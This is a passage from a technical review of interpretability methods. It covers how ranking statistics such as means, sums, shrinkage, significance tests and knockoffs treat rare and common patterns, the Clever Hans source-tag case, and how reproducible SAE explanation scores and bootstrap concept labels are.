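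*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and Jiao, 2026) uses "absorption" for the opposite case, in which specific features collapse into a general one. Suppose c kinds of fruit are present and each active feature adds a penalty of λ. Separate features then add a penalty of cλ. A single "fruit" feature adds only λ, but it loses what distinguishes each kind, which adds an error of α² per kind. The single feature gives the lower total when λ is above α²c/(c − 1), which is 0.375 for three kinds and α = 0.5.

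The original kind of absorption appeared in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, and it was more common in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active features. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity under the same conditions, so absorption could explain part of their result, though their test is not designed to detect it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of the tokens it should and misses an arbitrary 5%. If ten new texts each contained one randomly chosen token that starts with S, the feature would fire on all ten about 60% of the time.

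Training the SAE differently can greatly reduce absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs in which the first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activations by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. If the "short" feature is in a later group, the first group must reconstruct the activations without it, so "starts with S" has to fire on "short" as well. On first-letter tasks with an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. Reconstruction was slightly worse (70% of the variance explained instead of 72%), and training took about 50% longer.

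*Tree SAE* (2026) also includes general and specific features by design, and requires the general "parent" to fire whenever its specific "child" does. This alone doesn't prove that the two are related. One supposed child fired only where its parent was weakly active, on texts unrelated to the parent's concept.

Absorption is unlikely to be the only reason for low sensitivity in wide SAEs. Tian and colleagues found that the average sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs also fell as the number of features grew.

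## Why do patterns seen in few inputs rank high in global explanations?

Checking the precision, recall and sensitivity of even one feature takes a lot of work, and a model can have thousands. Researchers therefore often start from a global explanation, a ranked list of what matters most to the model over a whole dataset, and look closely only at the top entries. The list may rank features or input patterns such as words, phrases and image marks. Some occur in far fewer inputs than others, and these have the least reliable scores. Some ways of combining the scores can fill the top of the list with rare features or patterns that have no real effect.

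### Combining scores from single inputs

Most global rankings begin with local importance scores, which divide the model's output on one input among the patterns in that input. A common choice is the Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when a pattern is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the patterns could be added.

Write φᵢⱼ for the importance of pattern j on input i, and nⱼ for the pattern's support. A program can combine the scores from those nⱼ inputs in three simple ways:

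- Sum: Sⱼ = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ
- Mean: mⱼ = Sⱼ / nⱼ
- Maximum: Mⱼ = maxᵢ φᵢⱼ

The sum equals nⱼ × mⱼ, so it depends on both how common a pattern is and how strong it is. Averaging over the whole dataset, including inputs without the pattern, gives the same ranking. The mean mⱼ ignores how common the pattern is, and the maximum depends on a single input.

Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, showed how much this choice can matter. Their classifier predicted interest in a luxury retailer from which of several million websites people had visited. The model was linear, so each website had one fixed coefficient, which was also its mean contribution when present. Ranking by coefficient put ebay.com 17th. They also scored websites for each person by looking for the smallest set of visits whose removal would change the prediction,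 then added up the scores. Ranking by total score put ebay.com first, because so many people had visited it.

To compare the lists, they kept only the top k websites from each and counted how many people the model still classified correctly as interested. For almost any k, the coefficient list accounted for only about half as many people as the list ranked by summed scores. This is a good reason to use sums if the aim is to account for as many predictions as possible, but it doesn't show which scores are reliable.

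### How noise reaches the top

Suppose a pattern's score on each input is its true effect plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The mean score over n inputs then has a standard error of σ/√n. If σ = 1, the standard error is 0.5 for a pattern seen in 4 inputs and 0.05 for one seen in 400.

If 1,000 patterns have support 4 and no effect, their means are random draws with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is expected to be about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the largest mean will be near 3.24 × 0.5 = 1.62. About 159 of these patterns will have a mean above 0.5, so a real pattern with an effect of 0.5 and support 400 will rank roughly 160th.

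Scores can be noisy even when the explanation method is exact. For models built from decision trees, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, compute Shapley values exactly, and running the program again gives the same scores. A word's score still varies from one text to the next because the model combines the word with whatever surrounds it. A word that occurs only four times may therefore rank high because it happened to appear in texts where it helped.

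Sums have the opposite problem, because the noise in a sum of n scores has a standard deviation of σ√n, which grows with support. Among 1,000 patterns with no effect and support 10,000, the largest sum is expected to be about 324, which is higher than the real pattern's sum of about 200.

The table compares the real pattern with the two groups that have no effect. For each group, it gives the largest value expected among 1,000 patterns. The last two rows preview two of the remedies.

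| Measure | No effect, support 4 | Effect 0.5, support 400 | No effect, support 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Sum | 6.5 | 200 | 324 |
| Maximum | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| z-score | 3.2 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Shrunken mean | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

Ranking patterns by their maximum score works badly for both common and rare patterns. A common pattern has more chances to produce an extreme score, and a large number of rare patterns together also have many chances to produce one.

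Many programs add up absolute scores so that positive and negative effects don't cancel out. This worsens the bias towards common patterns, because the noise doesn't cancel either. With σ = 1, the average absolute score is 0.80 for a pattern with no effect and 0.90 for one with an effect of 0.5, so the ranking depends almost entirely on support.

In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) show both kinds of error in real text. They looked for the words that best separated Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches about abortion in 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate of use from the other's, the top Democratic word was "to" and the top Republican word was "the". When they used the ratio of the odds instead, the top words were ones that only one party had used, such as "bankruptcy" for the Democrats and "Chinese" for the Republicans. They attribute both lists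 to a failure to allow for sampling variation.

### Minimum support

The simplest remedy is to drop rare patterns before ranking. It is standard in association-rule mining, a method for finding rules such as "people who buy bread also buy butter". For a rule that pattern A goes with label y, the two basic quantities are

support(A → y) = share of all inputs that contain A and have label y

confidence(A → y) = share of the inputs containing A that have label y

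A word that occurs once always has a confidence of 1 for its text's label, so the method considers only rules above a minimum support. Other work in this field usually uses a count or a firing rate as the threshold. For example, *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for generating texts that activate chosen SAE features, excludes features that fire less than 0.001% or more than 2% of the time.

Monroe and colleagues object that a threshold generally removes only the worst cases. Their example is a published list of baby names that best signal highly educated parents, which was limited to names given at least ten times. They suspect that nearly every name on the list was given ten times or only slightly more. The same problem arises in the example above. If the 1,000 patterns with no effect had support 10 instead of 4, their largest mean would still be about 1.02, twice the real effect of 0.5.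 The threshold needed also depends on the size of the real effect. Support would have to exceed about 42 for the largest mean to fall below 0.5, and about 168 for it to fall below a real effect of 0.25.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage keeps every pattern but pulls its estimate towards zero, and pulls harder when there is less data. If true effects follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, the best estimate of a pattern's effect is

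shrunken mean = m × n / (n + σ²/τ²)

With σ = 1 and τ = 0.25, the factor is n/(n + 16). The lucky pattern drops from 1.62 to 0.32, while the real one drops only from 0.50 to 0.48.

The ranking depends on τ. In this example, the order reverses only if τ is below about 0.33. If τ were 1, the factor would be n/(n + 1) and the lucky pattern would stay on top, at 1.30. Researchers can estimate τ by checking how much more the observed means vary than noise alone would explain. But the formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, and a few large effects among thousands of zeros don't. With τ = 0.25, it treats a true effect of 2 as nearly impossible. A rare pattern with that effect and a support of 4 would have its estimate shrunk to about 0.4, below the estimate for the ordinary common pattern.

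Monroe and colleagues apply the same idea to word counts. Suppose party A uses word w yₐ times in nₐ words, and party B uses it y_b times in n_b words. They add an imaginary α_w uses to each count, as if they had seen some text beforehand, and write α₀ for the total over all words. (These imaginary counts define what statisticians call a Dirichlet prior.) The difference in log-odds is

δ = log[(yₐ + α_w) / (nₐ + α₀ − yₐ − α_w)] − log[(y_b + α_w) / (n_b + α₀ − y_b − α_w)]

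and its variance is approximately

Var(δ) ≈ 1/(yₐ + α_w) + 1/(y_b + α_w)

The method then ranks words by z = δ/√Var(δ). Suppose parties A and B each speak 50,000 words and α_w is 0.5. A word that A uses six times and B never uses has δ = 2.6 but z = 1.7. A word that A uses 300 times and B uses 100 times has a smaller δ, 1.1, but z = 9.5, so it ranks higher.

Giving every word the same small α_w has little effect on words like "the", whose counts run into the thousands. Monroe and colleagues therefore made α_w proportional to how often senators use each word across all topics. That gives "the" a large α_w, which pulls its log-odds difference strongly towards zero. Five function words, including "the" and "of", dropped out of the Republican top 20, and "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary" replaced them.

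They also tried a prior that sets most unclear differences to exactly zero, and ran it on speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where the parties should hardly differ. It found very few partisan words, and those were only slightly partisan. This is a useful check for any ranking method, since a method that reports its top 20 words as clearly partisan in these speeches would probably report clear differences for any data.

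### Significance tests

A z-score divides an estimate by its standard error. In the worked example, the lucky pattern scores 1.62/0.5 = 3.2 and the real one 0.5/0.05 = 10. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used this approach to find single words that give away the label in language datasets. If p₀ is the share of inputs with a certain label that one would expect by chance, and p̂ is the share among the n occurrences of a word, then

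z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Earlier work ranked words by pointwise mutual information, log(p̂/p(y)), where p(y) is the label's overall share. This measure does not depend on n, and Gardner and colleagues point out that ranking strictly by it would return words that appear only once.

Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. With three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3. At a significance level of 0.01, 28,000 tests would produce about 280 false alarms, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. The corrected test has an implicit support threshold, because even a word that always comes with the same label must occur at least 14 times to be flagged; (1/3)¹³ is still above 0.01/28,000. They count every occurrence, including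 repeats in one sentence pair, so the number of independent inputs may be smaller. *CKBP v2* (2023), which looks for such words in a dataset of commonsense statements, combines the same z-statistic with an explicit minimum of 20 occurrences and flags 83 of 3,852 words.

Many of the words with high z-scores in SNLI, such as "for" and "to", were very common and only slightly unbalanced across labels. Gardner and colleagues checked whether models had picked up these associations by giving them single-word inputs. On SNLI, the average predicted probability of a label was 8 to 15 points higher for words with a high z-score for that label than for words with a low one. On a smaller dataset, the difference was about 2 points.

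But a z-score depends on support as well as effect size. It equals the effect times √n/σ, so if σ is 1, an effect of 0.1 with support 10,000 and an effect of 0.5 with support 400 both score 10. It makes more sense to use z to decide which patterns to keep and the shrunken mean to rank them.

Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which is strict when a researcher expects hundreds of real findings and can tolerate a few mistakes. The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, defined in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) as

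FDR = E[false discoveries / all discoveries]

The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the D p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest rank d for which the p-value is at most (d/D) × q, where q is the acceptable false discovery rate, and keeps every pattern up to that rank. In the worked example with q = 0.05, the real pattern passes easily. The smallest p-value among the other patterns is about 0.0006, but it would have to be below 0.0001 for that pattern to be kept in second place.

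### Rankings of SAE features

Researchers now compare texts using SAE features, much as Monroe and colleagues compared them using words. They run two sets of texts through a model and rank the features by how differently they activate on each set. Recent studies handle sampling noise in quite different ways.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses one of the stricter procedures to find features linked to GPT-2 Small's failures at a simple task, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. It ranks features by Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The study tests all 24,576 features and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with α/m (for m tests), the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It uses this correction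 rather than false discovery control because a person then reads every significant feature against its published description, and a stricter error rate suits that step better.

Ranking by Cohen's d doesn't push rare features up the ranking if the means include the prompts on which a feature is zero. In that case n is the same for every feature, so d gives the same order as the usual t-statistic. A feature that fires on one failed prompt and nowhere else gets a t-statistic of only about 1, however strongly it fires. Rare patterns can rank too high when a mean covers only the inputs that contain the pattern.

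*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) also standardises activations before comparing two classes of text. It then fits a series of regressions with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, and ranks features by their median position across the fits. This favours features that stay near the top when the fit changes, but puts no limit on the number of false discoveries.

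*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a ranking by how much more often a feature fires on reasoning texts than on other texts:

ratio = (share of reasoning texts + 0.01) / (share of other texts + 0.01)

The added 0.01 works as a crude form of shrinkage. A feature that fires on 1% of reasoning texts and no other texts would have an infinite ratio without it, and has a ratio of 2 with it. A feature that fires on 50% of reasoning texts and 5% of other texts has a ratio of 8.5. But the constant doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so the first feature's ratio is 2 whether that 1% is one text or a thousand.

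This ranking also produced a different kind of false lead. In a test on Gemma 3 4B, 96 of the top 100 features responded to particular tokens. The other four depended more on context, but closer analysis found that none of them was a genuine reasoning feature. The features did fire more often on reasoning texts, so a significance test would have kept them, but firing more often on those texts doesn't show that they detect reasoning.

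Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare two sets of documents and rank features by the plain difference between the shares of documents in which they fire. Like Monroe and colleagues' difference in word use, this favours common features. With 1,000 independent documents in each set, a feature that fires in 50% of one and 46% of the other ranks above one that fires in 1% and 0%, even though the first difference has a z-score of 1.8 and the second 3.2. Jiang and colleagues have a language model write new labels for the top 200 features and turn them into at most ten hypotheses. Another model then checks every response for each hypothesised property. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than nine other models, by 20 percentage points. The check catches bad labels, but it uses the same responses,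 so it doesn't test whether a difference would appear in new ones.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes two rules for selecting features, one based on how often a feature fires and the other on its summed activation. Each rule lists the most prominent features in each of two sets of texts and keeps those on only one list. Summing gives common features an advantage here too. A feature just inside one list and just outside the other also counts as a difference, however small the gap.

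*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) is mainly about controlling false discoveries. Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences to look for features of the small model Pythia-70M that help tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The method gives each feature a *knockoff*, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no information about the label beyond what the real features carry. A regression then predicts the label from the features and their knockoffs. Each feature's statistic W is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.

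For a feature with no real connection to the label, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones lie above t. The method picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of 512 features, so at most 11 features could have scored below −t. About 13 of the 129 may be false selections, but the guarantee applies to the average over repeated experiments, not to this particular list.

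A feature can miss the cutoff because its effect is small or because the regression attributed its effect to a similar feature. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations therefore doesn't follow. The guarantee also depends on modelling how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar used a bell curve, but SAE features are never negative and are usually zero on many inputs.

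The method needed more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar first cut 32,768 features to the 512 with the highest average activation. The third-ranked feature fired on only 5.2% of sentences, which suggests that less common features can be informative. The cut probably removed any much rarer features before the test, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that it may miss rare but important ones.

### Rare patterns that matter

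Some rare patterns deserve a high rank. "Bankruptcy", one of the odd words in the Senate speeches, had a real connection with abortion because a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to stop abortion clinic protesters from using bankruptcy to avoid paying fines. Monroe and colleagues mention this in a footnote, and argue only that such words shouldn't top a list of what divides the parties.

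Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths over the following twenty years from 79 facts about each of 14,407 people, mostly measurements and test results. The usual bar chart shows the average size of each measurement's effect, which depends on both how large the effect is and how many people it applies to. If an abnormal test result raises predicted risk by 2 units for 1% of people, the test's average effect is 0.02, less than that of a measurement that shifts everyone's risk by 0.05. Lundberg and colleagues instead plotted one dot per person for each measurement, placed by the size and direction of the effect. These plots showed that many medical tests have a large effect on predicted risk for a small number of people. The rare large effects always raised predicted risk, which Lundberg and colleagues attributed to there being many ways to die unusually early but few ways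 to live unusually long.

When Shapley values are computed exactly, a single dot far out in the tail shows that the model gave one person's test result a large weight. One dot isn't enough to show that the model would do the same for other people with that result. A low count is therefore a reason to doubt that the pattern usually matters, but not that it mattered for this person.

In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) keep smaller groups visible by grouping inputs by their local explanations. They give each group its own ranking and count the inputs it covers. In a test with artificial data, one variable decided the label for 75% of inputs and a second variable decided it for the rest. The method put 1,436 of 2,000 inputs in a group that depended almost entirely on the first variable and 564 in a group that depended mostly on the second. A single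 average would have rated the second variable as moderately important for all inputs. But a quarter of the data is not rare, and a much smaller group could be merged into a larger one if the researcher asks for too few groups.

Jiang and colleagues tested something closer to the rare case. They planted unusual combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, in 10 of 1,000 texts, and searched for pairs of SAE features that occurred together. Their measure was normalised pointwise mutual information:

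NPMI = log[p(i,j) / (p(i)p(j))] / −log p(i,j)

The search recovered the planted combinations, but a language model that read the texts directly found them only some of the time. NPMI equals 1 whenever two features always occur together, whether in ten texts or in one. This makes it well suited to rare pairs, but it also gives high scores to coincidences. If 1,000 features each fired in one randomly chosen text out of 1,000, about 500 pairs would coincide by chance and score 1.

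A further test separates the real pairs from the coincidences. In training data for the language model Tulu 3, Jiang and colleagues found that mathematical prompts were associated with the word "hope" in the answers, which came from the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts that varied five properties of the original ones and gave them to the trained model. The model had learned the phrase and even used it in answers to some programming questions.

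### The source tag in the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of an uncommon pattern that mattered. An older type of image classifier, trained on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, recognised horses very accurately in test images. But for some horse pictures, a heatmap of the pixels behind the decision highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed.

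Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same photos relied on the horse and rider instead, and its output hardly changed when the tag was removed. The tag was a shortcut, a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training. The paper names such behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

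Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts them automatically:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class. The method they used divides the classifier's output among the pixels so that the shares add up to the output.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size and shape.
3. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is and group them by spectral clustering, which looks for sets with strong links inside and weak links between them.
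4. Examine the eigenvalues that the clustering produces. A large jump between one eigenvalue and the next suggests that the groups are well separated, and a person then looks at those groups.

For the horse class, the analysis found four strategies. The classifier relied on a horse and rider, on hurdles and other riding equipment, on a source tag in upright pictures, or on a source tag in wide ones. Averaging all the heatmaps would have mixed these strategies and split the tag's share between two positions. The analysis also found a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make pictures square, which for aeroplanes was usually plain blue sky.

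Later work extended the method to larger datasets. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) plots the clustering's intermediate results on a two-dimensional map so that a person can see the groups. A rerun, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), coloured half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset red and obtained two clear clusters, one for colour and one for shape. This confirms that the method can separate strategies, but because half the zeros were coloured, it doesn't show that the method can find a strategy used on only a few inputs. Clustering also needs enough similar examples to form a group, and four odd heatmaps among thousands may be too few.

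A support threshold could have hidden the source tag, depending on how it was set. Suppose 500 of the 9,963 photographs show horses. About 100 of those would then carry the tag, or 1% of the collection. A minimum count of 20 would keep the tag on the list, but a minimum of 2% of all photographs would remove it. If nearly every tagged photograph shows a horse, the tag's z-score would be above 40, so a significance test would easily keep it.

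The 2% threshold would have hidden why the classifier recognised many of the horses. Test accuracy would not have revealed it either, because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags. Low support is also easy to fix for an image mark like this one, because Lapuschkin and colleagues could paste the tag onto as many pictures as they needed to test its effect, however few had carried it originally.

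## Would a second sample give the same result?

An explanation or score based on one sample may change with another. The most direct way to check is to repeat the work with new examples, a different corpus or explainer, or a retrained SAE, and see what stays the same.

### Scoring the same features again

Van der Ben and colleagues did this for explanation scores. They took one SAE for Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features, and one for Apertus-8B, with 65,536. In each experiment they aimed to score about 250 features and changed one thing:

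- Corpus: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, or code from GitHub.
- Draw: five random draws of ten excerpts from a feature's 100 strongest, each with its own explanation and scores.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini, given the same ten excerpts.
- Wording: the original explanation and three paraphrases, tested on the same excerpts.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, the team computed purity, which is high if a feature's strongest activations fall on excerpts that clearly express the described concept.

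To measure consistency they used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's score when the researchers repeat the measurement. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time. The paper follows the convention that values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. The table gives the ICC for Pythia, then Apertus.

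| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation hardly affected its detection or simulation score, and changing the explainer affected detection only moderately. Drawing ten other excerpts from the same corpus almost eliminated the differences between features.

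Many projects use scores to pick out the best-explained features, so van der Ben and colleagues also compared the top of the rankings. For the k best features in each of two runs, the Jaccard index is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists from N features have an index of about k/(2N − k), and the *lift* is the observed index divided by this figure. Between draws, the lift for the top ten by detection was 2.1 on Pythia (239 features) and 1.0 on Apertus (159 features). For simulation, it was 0.8 and 1.0. Even a lift of 2.1 means that two lists of ten shared only about 0.9 features on average, compared with 0.4 for random lists. With paraphrases, the top-ten lists by detection on Pythia shared about nine features.

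### Why the averages look steady

The average detection score showed none of this, staying between 0.61 and 0.63 on Pythia and at 0.60 on Apertus over the five draws. An average over 239 features would be steady even if every score were noise, because the errors cancel. Detection scores on Pythia had a standard deviation of about 0.056 within a draw, so the standard error of their average was only 0.004.

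Noise does not average out in a single feature's score. The scorer gives yes-or-no answers on ten activating and ten non-activating excerpts, so one changed answer moves the detection score by 0.05. With an ICC of 0.18, the lasting differences between features have a standard deviation of only about 0.024, compared with about 0.05 for the noise. One changed answer is therefore enough to move a feature past many others.

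Similar explanations can get different scores. In all five draws, the explainer described one Pythia feature as algebraic or mathematical equations and expressions, in nearly the same words. The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Since the explanation hardly changed, the difference must come mainly from the excerpts used to test it. Comparing explanations takes little work, but it can't replace scoring them again.

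Simulation may be especially noisy here because of how the team ran it. The paper describes a prediction for every token, but the printed prompt is for one number per text. With ten texts and no real relationship, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.33, which is enough to produce swings of this size.

The average simulation scores varied widely across draws, from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus, although the paper describes mean scores as mostly stable. The five draws ranked in the same order on both models. Independent draws for hundreds of features wouldn't produce averages that vary this much and rank the same way on both models, so all features in a draw must have had something in common. Perhaps the same random seed picked excerpts at the same ranks for every feature. The version of the ICC used for draws counts such shared shifts as inconsistency.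 Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, removing them would raise the simulation ICC to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which is still poor.

### How far the result reaches

A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret than a low ICC across draws, because a feature that responds only to encyclopedia text should score differently on code. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. They cite a top-ten lift of 0.68 for simulation, but their table gives that figure for all pairs of corpora on Pythia, so it's unclear how much scores disagree between the Pile and C4.

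They also estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the corpus, the draw, the explainer, the wording and the SAE's design. The SAE's design accounted for 3% or less of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of model and score. The exception was the detection score on Apertus, where design accounted for 15% and the corpus for 46%. This is mainly a problem for comparisons between papers, which rarely use the same corpus and excerpts.

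The experiments cover one layer per model, one scorer, and two explainers of similar ability. The fuzzing scores averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, far below the 0.73 to 0.77 that Paulo and colleagues reported, so there was little difference between features for repeated runs to reproduce. Many features also fired in fewer than ten excerpts, so their pools of the 100 strongest excerpts had to include some where the feature didn't fire, which may explain some of the instability.

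Relying on a single scorer is probably the smallest of these worries. *C2R* (2026), a paper on reducing feature absorption, scored explanations on 15 unseen excerpts per feature with GPT-5-mini and then again with GPT-5. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE training method. As with paraphrases, scores agree well as long as the excerpts stay the same.

### The stability check

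Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check that researchers can run before they interpret any scores. It repeats the evaluation several times while varying one factor, by default the random draw, and applies two thresholds:

- The ICC should be at least 0.5. Below that, the scores are unreliable.
- The top-k lift should be at least 2. Below that, the list of best features is close to a random selection.

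None of the four scores passes both tests across draws on either model. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a score can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing.

The threshold for lift is lenient. With 239 features and k = 10, two lists reach a lift of 2 when they share about 0.8 features on average. Anyone who plans to use the ten best features should also check how many features the lists share.

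A metric that fails may only need more data. If the noise is independent from draw to draw, the average of m draws has a reliability of

m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC).

For detection on Pythia, it would take five draws to reach 0.5 and 14 to reach 0.75. On Apertus, it would take 14 draws to reach 0.5 and 40 to reach 0.75. Testing each explanation on more excerpts in a single run should help in much the same way.

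### Reporting several candidate concepts

Repeated scoring shows whether a score is reliable, but a researcher may care more about whether the label itself would change. Yan and colleagues measure this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates new samples by resampling the one at hand. Their procedure works with any method that picks a concept from a fixed list:

1. Draw K new datasets from the probing dataset, each of the original size, with replacement. Some inputs appear several times in a resample, and about 37% don't appear at all.
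2. Run the explanation method on each resample and record the concept it picks.
3. Sort the concepts by how often they came up, and add them to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least t of the K runs.

Suppose 100 runs label a neuron "snow" 60 times, "ski" 25 times, "winter" 11 times and something else four times. With t = 95, the method reports the set {snow, ski, winter}. Reporting only "snow" would hide that 40 of the runs gave a different label.

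In the main experiment, Yan and colleagues applied this to neurons of ResNet-50, with K = 100 and t = 95. They explained each neuron with CLIP-Dissect and with NetDissect, which compares where a neuron responds in an image with human annotations of where each concept appears. NetDissect tended to give concrete concepts and steadier results. CLIP-Dissect's concepts were more varied and abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but it sometimes found a concept that NetDissect missed. A further experiment added two other classifiers. The table shows how often the most frequent concept came up and how many concepts, on average, covered 90% of the runs.

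| Classifier | CLIP-Dissect | NetDissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9%, 3.1 concepts | 79.2%, 2.1 concepts |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2%, 5.9 concepts | 91.3%, 1.3 concepts |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7%, 5.6 concepts | 27.8%, 7.0 concepts |

Yan and colleagues suggest that NetDissect is more stable because it uses the location of concepts. That can't be the whole explanation, since it was much less stable than CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base. Stability also doesn't show that a label is right, because a method that labeled every neuron "dog" would score 100%.

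The bootstrap adds little computation when the runs can share most of the work. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added only about 30% to the running time, because the program computes the activations once. Language-model explanations would need a new call for every resample. At Paulo and colleagues' price of $200 per million features, 100 runs on a million features would cost $20,000, and someone would still have to decide which differently worded explanations count as the same concept.

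### Does the set contain the right concept?

Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains c\*, the best concept in the list. They state the bound differently in the main text and the appendix, and neither version matches the bound that follows from their argument.

Let p be the probability that a single run picks a wrong concept, and let k be the number of runs that the set accounts for. If c\* is not in the set, every run that picked c\* is among the remaining K − k. At least k runs must then have been wrong. If the runs are independent, the set therefore contains c\* with at least the probability of fewer than k errors:

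P(c\* in the set) ≥ Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(K−i), summed from i = 0 to k − 1,

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of K. (Strictly, k should be the threshold t, which is fixed in advance, because the number of runs the set accounts for depends on the data.)

The main text has the same terms but stops at i = K − k − 1. The appendix stops there too and also swaps p and 1 − p. The error comes from a step in the appendix that should calculate the probability of *at least* a certain number of correct runs but instead adds up the probabilities of smaller numbers. With K = 100, k = 95 and p = 0.05, the corrected bound is practically 1, the main text's is 0.44, and the appendix's is practically 0. Both published versions get weaker as the set grows, which can't be right because adding a concept never makes a set less likely to contain c\*.

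Even with the corrected generalisation bound, we can't calculate p without knowing how far c\* is ahead of the next-best candidate, which nobody knows in advance. That lead may also be almost zero if "ski" and "skiing" are both on the list.

The more serious problem is that the runs are not independent. The value of p refers to a *fresh* probing dataset, but all K resamples come from a single dataset. If that dataset favours the wrong concept, most of the resamples will too.

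Suppose only two concepts compete, the difference between their scores follows a bell curve, and a fresh dataset would favour the wrong one 20% of the time. With K = 100 and t = 95, the set leaves out the right concept only if at least 95 runs are wrong. The probability of that is about 10⁻⁵⁹ if the runs are independent, but about 0.9% if they are resamples of one dataset. Increasing K hardly helps, because more resamples add no new data. Even with unlimited resamples, the probability stays above 0.6%.

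An error rate of 0.9% is still good, but it would rise to about 6% if the two concepts were almost tied. The set would then behave much like an ordinary 95% confidence interval, though it would miss more often if many concepts were nearly tied. The set is best read as a measure of how sensitive the label is to the particular inputs in the dataset. It can't reveal anything the dataset lacks, such as the dates missing from the concert reviews.

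### Training the SAE again

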